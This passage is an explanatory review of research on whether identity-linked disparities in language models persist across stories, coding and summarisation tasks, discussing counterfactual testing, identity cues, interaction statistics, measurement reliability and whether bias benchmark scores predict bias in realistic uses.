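# Whether identity-linked disparities in language models persist across coding and summarisation tasks

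## What is an identity-linked disparity, and why might the task matter?

Large language models are computer systems that produce text in response to a written request, called a prompt. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people use the same model to write stories, program computers and condense long documents. An identity-linked disparity is a systematic difference in a model's output between groups of people, such as women and men or Black and White users, when the task gives no reason for the difference. Most of the early evidence came from sentence completions and stories, which leaves open whether the same disparities appear in code and summaries.

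An identity-linked disparity can be found by running the same prompt many times with "I am a woman" at the top, then many times with "I am a man", and comparing the outputs. If the prompt asks the model to continue a story about somebody's first day at a hospital, the new arrival might be a nurse more often in one set and a surgeon more often in the other. If it asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers, the code in one set might crash more often on an empty list, or its comments might more often be written for a beginner. If it asks for a 100-word summary of a case note, the record a social worker keeps on a client, the summary might omit the client's trouble with stairs more often for one social worker than for the other, although the note is identical.

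### Cues and counterfactual tests

An identity cue is anything in the prompt that signals a group, such as "I am a woman". *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of cue by adding them to requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The four were an outright statement (a stored note that the user is a Black male), a first name (a note that the user is called Tyrone), a dialect ("I done had unexplained weight loss") and an earlier conversation with the chatbot.

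These cues are poor substitutes for one another. Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved a model's answers from those it gave with no cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 under the same cue, while the shifts for the same group under different cues correlated at only about 0.66. So the way a prompt signalled race mattered more than which race it signalled, and in legal advice from GPT-5.2 even the direction of the gap depended on the cue. Comparing a coding study that uses names with a story study that states gender outright therefore changes both the task and the cue.

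A difference between responses counts as a disparity only when the task gives no reason for it. A question about a health risk specific to one group should get a different answer for that group, but a founder's sex should not affect the answer to a request for a fair split of company shares. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, gave models that request from a co-founder who wants to email two partners. With "male" in the prompt, Grok-4 drafted an email that proposed 40% for the sender and final say on key matters. With "female", it proposed 33% each and a role built around team building and investor relations. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) uses the term "counterfactual invariance" for the ideal that a model should respond consistently when demographic information is irrelevant to the task.

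A disparity is not necessarily harmful. For example, few users would object to a chatbot that tends to give a story's hero the same gender as the user.

In a counterfactual test, researchers run the same prompt with only the identity cue changed and compare the outputs. Social scientists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on chatbots. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) recounts a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent fictitious applications for thousands of jobs. Applications with names like Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

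A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single pair of outputs can't establish a disparity. Small changes in wording can also affect the result. Eloundou and colleagues, who work on OpenAI's models, asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. The mix of teaching and engineering projects varied with the user's name, but the difference disappeared when they changed "5" to "some". A usable test therefore needs many runs, many wordings and an estimate of the noise floor, which is the gap between groups that random sampling and wording would produce on their own.

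### Whose identity is it?

In the case-note prompt, "I am a woman" describes the social worker. If the note instead said that the client was a woman, the experiment would test something different. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes, for text in general, between the gender of the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. For a chatbot, these become the subject identity (who the text or program is about), the user identity (who is asking) and the assigned persona (who the prompt tells the model to be, as in "You are a female software engineer").

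Eloundou and colleagues draw a similar distinction between first-person fairness, toward the user, and third-person fairness, toward people whom a system ranks or judges. They point out that people may use chatbots more to write their own résumés than to screen other people's.

Research began with bias towards the people a text describes. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, found that most bias measures looked at these people, since the group and the evidence of bias then appear in the same passage and are easier to analyse. Such findings are hard to extrapolate to programming. A function that sorts numbers describes no people, so a finding about how models portray women in stories doesn't apply to it, though the task can still have a user and perhaps a persona.

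### Worse service, stereotypes and unequal decisions

The three prompts also risk different kinds of harm. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 papers and frameworks and built a taxonomy of harms. Three of its categories matter most here. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups. Code that fails its tests more often for women would be a clear case. A representational harm occurs when output reinforces beliefs that rank or stereotype social groups, which is the usual worry about stories. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds opportunities or resources, such as jobs, housing or care.

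If an official uses a summary to set a client's hours of home care, a missing sentence about stairs can lead to an unequal decision. A program can produce unequal decisions more directly if it scores loan applicants rather than sorting numbers.

A study that measures one kind of disparity can miss another. Eloundou and colleagues tested six OpenAI models and found no significant difference between genders or races in the quality of responses, including their accuracy. They did find stereotypes, which a study of accuracy alone would have missed. Across random English prompts, a model acting as judge detected harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs, but the rate depended heavily on the task. For requests to write a story, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged above 2%, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task.

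### What completions and stories showed

In an open-ended completion, the model continues or invents text with few constraints. The early reference point is *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019), in which GPT-2, a text predictor that OpenAI released that year, completed sentences from their openings. Five openings concerned respect ("The man was known for") and five concerned occupation ("The woman worked as"). The openings described women, men, Black people, White people, gay people or straight people, and GPT-2 produced 500 completions for each group in each context.

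Two popular tools for scoring the mood of a text rated a sentence about someone who worked as a pimp for 15 years as neutral. The researchers therefore defined "regard", meaning how highly a sentence leads readers to think of the group it mentions, and trained a classifier to score it. The classifier learned from only 212 hand-labelled sentences and was right a little under 80% of the time, so the exact sizes of the gaps are somewhat uncertain.

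Black and gay people drew more negative completions than White and straight people in both contexts. But completions were more negative for men in sentences about respect and for women in sentences about work. The gender gap reversed with the topic, even though the model and the kind of task stayed the same.

GPT-2 is now outdated, and it had none of the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. But researchers still use stories to test newer models. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) notes that short stories often serve as test cases for bias audits, even in research that isn't about fiction. In one of the largest recent examples, *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models for bedtime stories, using matched prompts that differed only in whether the child was a daughter or a son. They repeated the comparison with different narrators and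 family countries of origin, ran every combination five times and kept 62,873 stories. Then they counted words to do with agency (acting and achieving) and communion (warmth and connection).

| Words per 1,000 | Stories for daughters | Stories for sons | Adjusted change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |

When Muthukumarana and colleagues pooled the models, both differences kept their direction for all 35 countries and all 12 narrators, but the effect was small. By the rates in the table, a 150-word story for a son would have less than half an agency word more and about half a communion word fewer than one for a daughter. It is unclear how much of this a parent would notice. When three reviewers compared 50 pairs of stories, their impressions correlated fairly well with the communion counts (0.67) but weakly at best with the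 agency counts (0.25, with a confidence interval that included zero). The child's role in these prompts is also unusual. She is the audience rather than the user, and she is not necessarily the subject, because a story for a daughter can have a boy as its hero.

The results for subject identity are worse. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) fixed one attribute of a story's main character, such as religion or income, and recorded which other attributes the models filled in. Across about 650,000 stories in ten languages, each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 associations that a human panel rated as harmful. Twelve of the models, for example, disproportionately gave Jewish characters jobs in finance. Yet frontier models score almost perfectly on BBQ, a well-known multiple-choice test for stereotyped answers, with Claude Opus at 99.7%. A model can evidently avoid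 stereotypes on such a test and still write them into stories.

### Two expectations about code and summaries

One reason to expect smaller disparities in code and summaries is that the model has less to invent. A story prompt leaves the model to supply a name, a job and a temperament, and it can draw on stereotypes for all three. A sorting function has to put the numbers in order, and a summary has to be faithful to its source document. The 2021 survey by Sheng and colleagues separated tasks that continue a text from tasks that transform one text into another, and described the second class, which includes summarisation, as "relatively more constrained". Writing code fits neither class neatly, since the model starts from scratch but tests can check the result. Eloundou and colleagues similarly found the highest rates of harmful gender stereotypes in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

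One might instead expect disparities to persist across tasks, because the same model produces all three outputs. Any associations it picked up in training are present both when it writes the story and when it writes the function. Sheng and colleagues took this view in 2019, warning that biases in language models would affect the many other tasks built on top of them.

Neither argument settles much. Code leaves more room for choice than the sorting example suggests, because two correct functions can differ in how they handle bad input, how readable they are and how much explanation comes with them. A 100-word summary of a 2,000-word note omits about 95% of the text, and the note doesn't determine which 95%, so the model still has a lot to select even when it invents little. The argument from a shared model is also incomplete. In a side experiment on a small Llama model, Muthukumarana and colleagues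 could easily identify the child's gender from the model's internal activity. But when they replaced that activity with activity from the opposite prompt, the counts of agency and communion words did not change reliably more than they did under random interference. A model can therefore carry information about identity that doesn't steer its output, at least at the points they tested.

A disparity could also be smaller in summaries than in stories and still do more harm, because omitting one symptom from a care record may matter more than a difference of half a word in a bedtime story.

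### Three meanings of persistence

A disparity found in one task can persist in another in three senses. The weakest is persistence of any disparity, which means that a model that treats two groups differently in stories also treats them differently in code, though not necessarily in the same way. Persistence of direction requires that the same group be treated worse in both. Persistence of ranking compares several models and holds when those with the largest disparities in stories also have the largest in code.

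A disparity can persist from one topic to another even if its direction changes. GPT-2's completions, for example, showed a gender gap in sentences about respect and in sentences about work, but in opposite directions. An average over both topics could have hidden the gap altogether.

We also can't assume in advance which group a disparity will favour. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024) asked five models for essays on why one group is better than another, then swapped the groups. They scored each essay from 2 (strongly for the group the prompt favoured) to −1 (for the other group). Mistral's essays averaged 0.56 when the prompt favoured Black people over White people. With the groups reversed, they averaged −0.28, so they tended to argue for Black people anyway. If Mistral then wrote worse code for Black users, a disparity would persist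 across the two tasks, but its direction would flip.

Models can keep the same ranking by size of gap across two tasks even when the direction of a gap changes. For example, one model can have a wider gap than another in both tasks, but favour women in the first and men in the second. Rankings can also change for reasons unrelated to the task. Staab and colleagues scored nine models from 2025 on the same 407 questions twice, changing only the identity cue, which was either an explicit statement of identity or a typical name. The average bias score was about 40% lower with names. GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored lowest both times, but among the highest scorers, Kimi K2 overtook Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B when names were used.

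## How can one test whether a disparity carries over from one task to another?

The most direct test is to give the same models the same identity cues in two or more tasks and check whether the gap between groups changes. Comparing a published study of stories with one of code is rarely an adequate substitute, because the two usually differ in models, groups and cues as well as task.

### Varying only the task

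Suppose a research team wants to know whether a gap between women and men in stories also appears in code and summaries. The team first chooses whose identity to vary. The user's identity is the easiest to vary in the same way across all three tasks. The team then keeps the models, the groups, the wording of the identity cue and its place in the prompt the same for every task. For example, every request might open with "I am a woman" or "I am a man", whether it asks for a story, a function or a summary.

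Next the team chooses an outcome for each task, ideally before it sees any results. For code it could use the pass rate, the share of generated programs that pass all their tests. For summaries it could count how many important facts from the document survive, and for stories it could ask readers how capable the hero seems. These outcomes capture different kinds of disparity. A lower pass rate means worse service, while a less capable hero is closer to a stereotype. If stories showed a gap and code didn't, the cause could be the different outcome rather than the different task. The team could address this by measuring both kinds of disparity in every task, for example by also rating how well each story is written and whether the comments in the code suit a beginner or an expert.

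The team can then estimate the gap between groups in each task and subtract one gap from the other. Statisticians call the result an interaction, or a "difference of differences", in the phrase of *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics*. For stories and summaries, a simple model is:

score = prompt + a × man + b × (man × summary) + noise

Here "prompt" is a baseline for each story premise or document, "man" is 1 if the cue is "I am a man" and 0 otherwise, and "summary" is 1 for summaries and 0 for stories. The gap is a in stories and a + b in summaries, so the team tests whether b differs from zero to find out whether the gap depends on the task.

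A disparity can persist even if b isn't zero. If men are ahead by 0.5 in stories and by 0.2 in summaries, b is −0.3, but the direction is the same in both. The team therefore has to look at the two gaps as well as b. Testing whether models keep the same ranking across tasks requires several models, and studies of this usually rely on correlations between bias scores.

Running every prompt many times doesn't solve the problem of having too few prompts. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn against treating repeated measurements of one subject as if they were independent. In this design the subject is the prompt, so a thousand runs of one story premise provide little evidence about stories in general. They suggest a mixed-effects model, which can use all the runs without assuming that they are independent. Researchers also need a noise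 floor for each task, meaning the size of disparity that would appear by chance, which they can estimate by shuffling the group labels.

### Significant in stories, not significant in summaries

The following numbers are invented. A team gives one model 280 story prompts and 280 documents to summarise. In each task, half the requests open with "I am a woman" and half with "I am a man". Readers rate how capable each story's hero seems, from 1 to 10, and count how many of 20 important facts each summary keeps.

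| Invented results | Stories (rating of hero) | Summaries (facts kept) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean for men | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Mean for women | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| Gap | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Effect size (gap ÷ standard deviation) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Standard error of the effect size | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| p-value | 0.01 | 0.18 |

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within a group. Dividing the gap between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation gives an effect size called Cohen's d, which lets researchers compare a gap in ratings with a gap in counted facts. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups didn't really differ. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

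By that rule the story gap is significant and the summary gap isn't, but this doesn't show that the disparity disappears in summaries. The two effect sizes differ by only 0.14. The standard error of that difference is √(0.12² + 0.12²), or about 0.17, which gives a p-value of about 0.41. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.19 to 0.47, so the invented results are compatible both with a difference of zero, which would mean that the disparity persists in full, and with a difference of 0.30, which would mean that it vanishes.

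The statistician Andrew Gelman described this error in a blog post, *the difference* (2005). In a later post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he showed that it isn't limited to results near the significance threshold. Two identical experiments can easily produce p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, since the difference between their estimates is only about 1.1 times its standard error. The mistake is common even in fields with long experience of such designs. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affected the sexes differently, and found that researchers tested the interaction only 29% of the time.

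An interaction is also harder to detect than a gap in a single task. If the true difference between the tasks were 0.14, the invented team would need about 1,600 outputs per group in each task, rather than the 140 it had, to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A language model can produce that many cheaply, but writing thousands of different prompts and paying people to read the stories would cost more.

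A non-significant interaction doesn't establish that a disparity persists either. To claim that the disparity is about the same size in both tasks, the team should decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, say 0.1, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

### Putting unlike outcomes on one scale

An effect size for pass rates has to be calculated differently, because a program either passes its tests or fails. One common method uses the odds of passing. If 75% of programs pass for men and 70% for women (again invented), the odds are 3 to 1 and about 2.33 to 1, a ratio of about 1.29. The natural logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by √3/π (about 0.55), gives an effect size of roughly 0.14.

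Effect sizes make tasks only partly comparable, because the standard deviation depends on which prompts the team picked. If the documents ranged from one-page letters to thick case files, the standard deviation of facts kept might double from 2.5 to 5. The effect size would then halve to 0.08, even though summaries for women would still omit 0.4 more facts on average. The raw gap is therefore worth reporting next to the effect size, though neither number measures harm.

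Another option is to measure the same outcome in both tasks. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, did this with 70 short texts, each describing a request, such as a loan application, with points for and against it. They varied the applicant's age, gender and background, and used the same texts, groups and cues to test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on a decision task and a summarisation task. In the decision task, the model answered "Yes" or "No" to the request, and they recorded the probability of "Yes". In the summarisation task, the model summarised the text and a script masked the words that revealed the applicant's identity. The researchers then asked the same yes-or-no question about the masked summary and again recorded the probability of "Yes".

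Two details weaken the comparison. Huijzer and Chen generated decisions at temperature 0, which nearly eliminates randomness, but generated summaries at 0.7, which added noise to the summary results. They also fitted a separate statistical model for each task, so their report that bias appeared in decisions but hardly at all in summaries rests on comparing two sets of significance tests. The estimated gaps were mostly much larger for decisions, so the contrast may well be real, but they would have needed to test the interaction between identity and task to establish it.

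### How an unreliable measure hides an effect

Noise in the measure can make a disparity seem to shrink when it hasn't. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true differences between the things scored, as opposed to random error. It is 1 for a perfect measure and 0 for pure noise. Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025), in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, derive its effect on a comparison between two fixed groups:

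observed effect size = true effect size × √reliability

Random error in a measure makes a disparity look smaller, because it leaves the average gap unchanged but spreads out the scores, and the effect size divides the gap by that spread. If the true effect size is 0.5 in both stories and summaries, a measure for stories with a reliability of 0.9 gives an observed effect size of 0.5 × √0.9, or about 0.47. A measure for summaries with a reliability of 0.4 gives 0.5 × √0.4, or about 0.32. The disparity appears a third smaller in summaries, although its true size is the same in both. The study would also need more than twice as many summaries as stories, about 314 against 140, for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

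A reliability of 0.4 is realistic. *Poli-Bias* (2026), which measures bias in what models write about international conflicts, used two language models as judges. Their agreement, measured by a statistic that estimates reliability, ranged from 0.37 to 0.83 depending on the model they were scoring. It was lowest for models whose paired answers barely differed. According to *Reliability and statistical power*, this happens because reliability depends on how much the true scores vary as well as on the noise. A judge that works well on stories, where outputs differ a lot, can therefore be unreliable on summaries that all resemble their source, so researchers have to measure its reliability again for each task.

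Once a team knows the reliability, it can correct for it. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, divides the observed effect size by the square root of the reliability, which turns 0.32 back into 0.5. He notes that researchers have long debated whether to make this correction. A team can also improve the measure by averaging the scores of several raters. With k similar raters, a reliability of r rises to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so four raters with a reliability of 0.4 each have a combined reliability of about 0.73. The observed effect size would then be about 0.43.

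Asking the same AI judge four times doesn't have this benefit if it makes the same mistake each time, because the square-root formula covers only random error. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested judges for position bias, a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in a pair. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability in the study when the test was repeated (0.992), but it was among the most biased by position. Similarly, a judge that systematically gives lower marks to stories with a female hero can create a gap that the storytelling model didn't produce.

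*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compares tasks that differ in both sample size and measurement. The researchers gave seven models several tasks with a user's gender, race or age in the prompt. When the models judged posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, 11 of 18 combinations of cue and attribute produced significant differences between groups. When the models wrote about political issues, the only open-ended task, 3 of 18 did. The forum task used 500 posts with yes-or-no answers. The writing task used only 166 prompts, and another language model scored the responses for political stance on a five-point scale. Open-ended writing might be less sensitive to who is asking, but fewer prompts and a noisier measure would also produce fewer significant results. Weeber and colleagues say they can't test the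 difference with one small open-ended dataset.

### Five applications, one set of conversations

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, came close to varying only the task. They took 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people whose gender, ethnicity, age and other characteristics were on record, and used each conversation as an identity cue by placing it before the same new questions. They put these questions to two models, Llama3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions covered medical advice, legal information, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Each answer was a yes, a no or a number, and the right answer never depended on the user's identity.

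Kearney and colleagues distinguish sensitivity from bias. A model is sensitive to an identity on a question if its answers differ significantly between that group and a reference group. It is biased in an application if the differences are in the same direction across the questions, so a model can be sensitive without being biased.

Both models were sensitive to gender and ethnicity in all five applications. On medical questions, for example, Llama3 answered Black and White users differently in a little under half of the cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The direction of the bias, however, changed with the application. Llama3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men and was more likely to give women favourable legal answers, but less likely to tell them that they qualified for government benefits. The disparity therefore persisted only in the weakest sense, that every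 application showed one. Kearney and colleagues fitted a separate model for each application, but this is less of a problem here because two significant gaps in opposite directions do differ from each other.

The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare across applications. The largest average salary gap was just over $400. For medical and legal questions, Kearney and colleagues selected those on which each model was most uncertain. Uncertain answers are presumably easier to change, so a larger effect in those applications could reflect the choice of questions. Conversations also differ in topic as well as writing style, and some users may have stated their identity outright. The researchers adjusted for the broad type of conversation but not for its topic.

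### The cue can change the answer

Weeber and colleagues reused 500 of these questions with different models and cues, and found the opposite disparity for age. When Kearney and colleagues used real conversations as the cue, models were less likely to advise older users to see a doctor and recommended lower salaries for them. When Weeber and colleagues stated the user's age in the prompt, models were over 10 percentage points more likely to advise older users to see a doctor and recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for them. The two studies also used different models, so the cue may not fully explain the reversal.

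Tonneau and colleagues kept the models and questions constant and changed the cue. They expanded questions from Kearney and colleagues' collection into 14.8 million prompts about health, salaries and law, and ran them on GPT-5.2 and two small open models. They then measured how each cue shifted a model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. These shifts had a correlation of about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue, and about 0.66 between different cues for the same group.

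The average of 0.66 covers a wide range. Names and explicit statements correlated at about 0.84, while dialect correlated with the other cues at only about 0.49. Swapping one list of names for another hardly mattered (0.99), even though the lists had few names in common. The correlation of 0.98 is compatible with unequal treatment of Black and White users, because it would still be perfect if a model took $1,000 off every salary recommendation for Black users.

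Tonneau and colleagues compared average outcomes for the two groups in nine cases, each pairing one task with one model. For race, and separately for gender, eight of the nine cases had at least two cues that gave gaps in opposite directions with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. They then used the most common conclusion across the cues in each case as a reference. Individual cues disagreed with it 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

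These percentages aren't error rates, because nobody knows the true direction. In two of the nine cases for race, five of the eight cue sources disagreed with the reference. Many of the gaps were also tiny. In GPT-5.2's salary advice, the ratio of Black to White outcomes ranged from 0.999 to 1.018 across cues. This counted as a reversal because, with millions of prompts, even a very small gap is statistically clear. The finding is better evidence of how easily a study can get the direction wrong than of how badly these models treat anyone.

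One reason for the disagreement is that models rarely infer a user's identity from some cues. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit statement, 9% to 36% of the time from a name, and less than 1% of the time from an earlier conversation. Cues also change the prompt in other ways. Including an earlier conversation made the average prompt four to seven times as long, and using dialect changed the wording of the question. OLMo2, one of the small models, never identified a user as Black from dialect, but dialect still produced its largest racial gaps. It may have been responding to the wording without associating it with any group.

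Weeber and colleagues found much higher correlations between cues, from 0.91 to 0.96. But they correlated the answers without first subtracting the answer each model gave when it had no cue. A serious symptom will get a "yes" under almost any cue, which pushes such correlations up. The results of their significance tests varied far more from cue to cue. A name in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) produced significant differences between groups in one of 24 combinations of task and attribute, an explicit statement by the user in 20, and a real earlier conversation in nine. Another cue led to exactly the same differences in only two of those nine.

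Two tasks tested with different cues therefore can't be compared cleanly. Using the same cue in both tasks solves that problem, but the result holds only for that cue. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting a separate result for each. In a cross-task study, that means using every cue in every task and checking whether the interaction has the same sign for each cue.

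## Does a model's bias score on one test predict its bias in another use?

So far, the evidence suggests that it mostly doesn't, although few studies have compared enough models to rule out a moderate relationship. The question matters because developers often summarise a model's bias in one score. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bias in Language Models* that Anthropic presented a better result on the multiple-choice test BBQ as an improvement from Claude 1 to Claude 2. A hospital could use such scores to choose a model for summarising patient records only if models ranked similarly for bias on the test and in summarisation.

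### From word embeddings to applications

Early studies of this question examined word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures bias in those numbers by checking, for example, whether words for men are closer to words about careers and words for women closer to words about family. Many researchers assumed that reducing this bias would also reduce bias in applications built on the embedding.

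Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made more and less biased versions of embeddings from two algorithms, word2vec and fastText, and trained hundreds of systems on them. Some systems worked out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution), and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets. They then compared each embedding's WEAT score with the gap in the system's accuracy between groups.

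No correlation between a model's bias score on a test and its bias in use held across tasks and languages. The clearest was a moderate correlation for coreference with word2vec embeddings, which disappeared with fastText. For gender bias in Spanish hate speech detection, there was no positive correlation under any condition.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two measures often captured different biases. For example, one WEAT word list covered maths and the arts, while the coreference test, WinoBias, covered occupations such as physician and secretary. They therefore took the words for WEAT from each application's own test data and repeated the comparison with 45 embeddings per setting. For coreference, the correlations rose from between −0.22 and 0.11 with the original lists to between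 0.83 and 0.91. For hate speech detection, they stayed between −0.23 and 0.33.

Poor matching therefore explains the failure in one application but not in the other. Katô and Miyao suggest that WinoBias, like WEAT, depends on links between particular words, whereas a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech. The high correlations also come from a favourable case, because the 45 embeddings were variants of one another and the researchers had strengthened or weakened the same associations that they then measured. The result shows that changing those associations changes the errors with pronouns, but it is weaker evidence of how two models from different developers would compare.

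*Choose Your Lenses* (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022) found a similar sensitivity in language models that predict a person's occupation from a biography. It measured how easily gender could be extracted from each model's internal representations. This measure accounted for 57% of the variation in the models' bias when computed on the same biographies, but only 2.5% when computed on WinoBias sentences.

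### The same occupations in longer texts

Lum and colleagues matched the content across tasks by using the same 40 occupations, half held mostly by men and half mostly by women. They tested three sizes of Meta's Llama-2 and four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM on three short tests and three realistic writing tasks.

Two of the short tests gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compared the probabilities that the next word would be male ("he", "his", "boy") and female ("she", "her", "girl"). The third had the model identify whom the pronoun referred to in WinoBias sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients".

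For the writing tasks, the models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, user personas (sketches of fictional customers that product designers use) and short paragraphs for English learners. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts for each occupation in each task. The researchers classed a text as male or female by the majority of its gendered pronouns and dropped texts that had none.

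They computed three scores. For one occupation, let m and f be the shares of texts about men and women, and let s and a be the shares that match and contradict the occupation's majority gender. Each score is an average over occupations:

neutrality = average of |m − f|

skew = average of (m − f)

stereotype = average of (s − a)

If a model makes 90% of its carpenters men and 90% of its nurses women, its neutrality score is 0.8 (despite the name, higher means less neutral), its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.8. If it makes 90% of both groups men, neutrality is still 0.8, but skew is 0.8 and the stereotype score is 0. For the "accountant is" tests, m and f are probabilities instead of shares. For WinoBias, the stereotype score is the difference in the probability of a correct answer between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

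The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama-2 scored as the least biased of the three sizes on all three short tests. The writing tasks gave nine comparisons, one for each combination of task and score, and this version was the least biased in only two. A size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average.

Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) later published a revised version under the same title. It dropped WinoBias, computed all three scores from the "accountant is" prompt, and added GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B to the writing tasks. The developers of these two models didn't provide next-word probabilities, so comparisons with the short test still covered seven models. In this version, the short test picked the right size of Llama-2 in three of nine comparisons, the number expected by chance. When choosing among all seven models, it was wrong in all nine, though random picks would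 also miss all nine about a quarter of the time if the comparisons were independent.

A rank correlation compares how two tests order all the models, not just which model ranks first. It is 1 if the orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Rank correlation with the short test, seven models | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
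| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. The realistic tasks hardly predicted each other either. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation across nine models was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and language exercises. The short test is unrealistic, since few real sentences that begin "accountant is" continue with "his", but that may not fully explain the low average.

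This second result matters more for code and summaries. The three writing tasks had a lot in common, including the occupations and the way of counting pronouns, yet the ranking didn't carry over from bedtime stories to paragraphs for language learners. It would be surprising if it carried over to Python functions.

The choice of winners is flawed because Lum and colleagues treated the lowest value as the least biased even when it was negative. On skew, a model that wrote almost entirely about women would therefore rank as less biased than a perfectly balanced one. The neutrality score avoids this problem, but its correlations with the short test were no better.

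### How much can seven models show?

With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. None of the nine correlations in the table came close, but a sample this small would usually miss a moderate relationship. If the true correlation were 0.6, the result would be significant only about a quarter of the time. The observed correlation of 0.57 between the short test and stories on skew has a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.3 to 0.9, so it is compatible with no relationship and with a very strong one. With nine models, the threshold falls only to about 0.70. A study would need around 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

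The nine correlations are more informative together than any one of them, and their average of 0.12 makes a strong relationship across all tasks and scores unlikely. But they all come from the same seven models, so they are far from nine independent experiments. The correlation was not significant, but this doesn't show that there is none.

The problem is worse because the seven models belong to only two families, and models in one family usually share much of their training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) examined 24 reward models, which score answers during post-training, and found that their rank on a standard benchmark was associated with their race and religion bias. When it compared models only with others in the same family, the correlations fell to −0.06 and −0.01. The association came almost entirely from differences between families, so the 24 models provided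 much less evidence than 24 unrelated models would have.

Noise in the measures also pulls correlations towards zero. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation times the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.9, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.8 × √(0.4 × 0.9), or 0.48. This is a concern here because when Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of each prompt on the Llama-2 models, scores varied significantly more on the short test than within any writing task.

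Lum and colleagues compared occupations within each of the three Llama-2 models, which gives 40 data points instead of the seven available from comparing models. When they averaged over ten wordings of each prompt, an occupation's skew on the short test correlated with its skew in the writing tasks at between 0.33 and 0.66. Both methods, for example, gave a strong female skew for housekeepers and receptionists and a strong male skew for carpenters. So a short test may indicate something about which jobs a model treats as male or female, even if it can't show which model is the most biased. But the result is fragile. When the researchers used a single wording for one measure and the ten-wording average for the other, the correlations ranged from −0.38 to 0.26.

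### Stories and questions from the same items

*Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared two formats more directly by turning BBQ's multiple-choice questions into story prompts. In one item, a man and a woman have both dropped out of graduate school. The multiple-choice version asks which of them decided to pursue a different career, and the right answer is "unknown". The story version adds that "one" planned to marry and adopt children while "the other" had an opportunity to work for an uncle, and the model is asked to continue the story. GPT-4 then identifies which character is the man and which is the woman.

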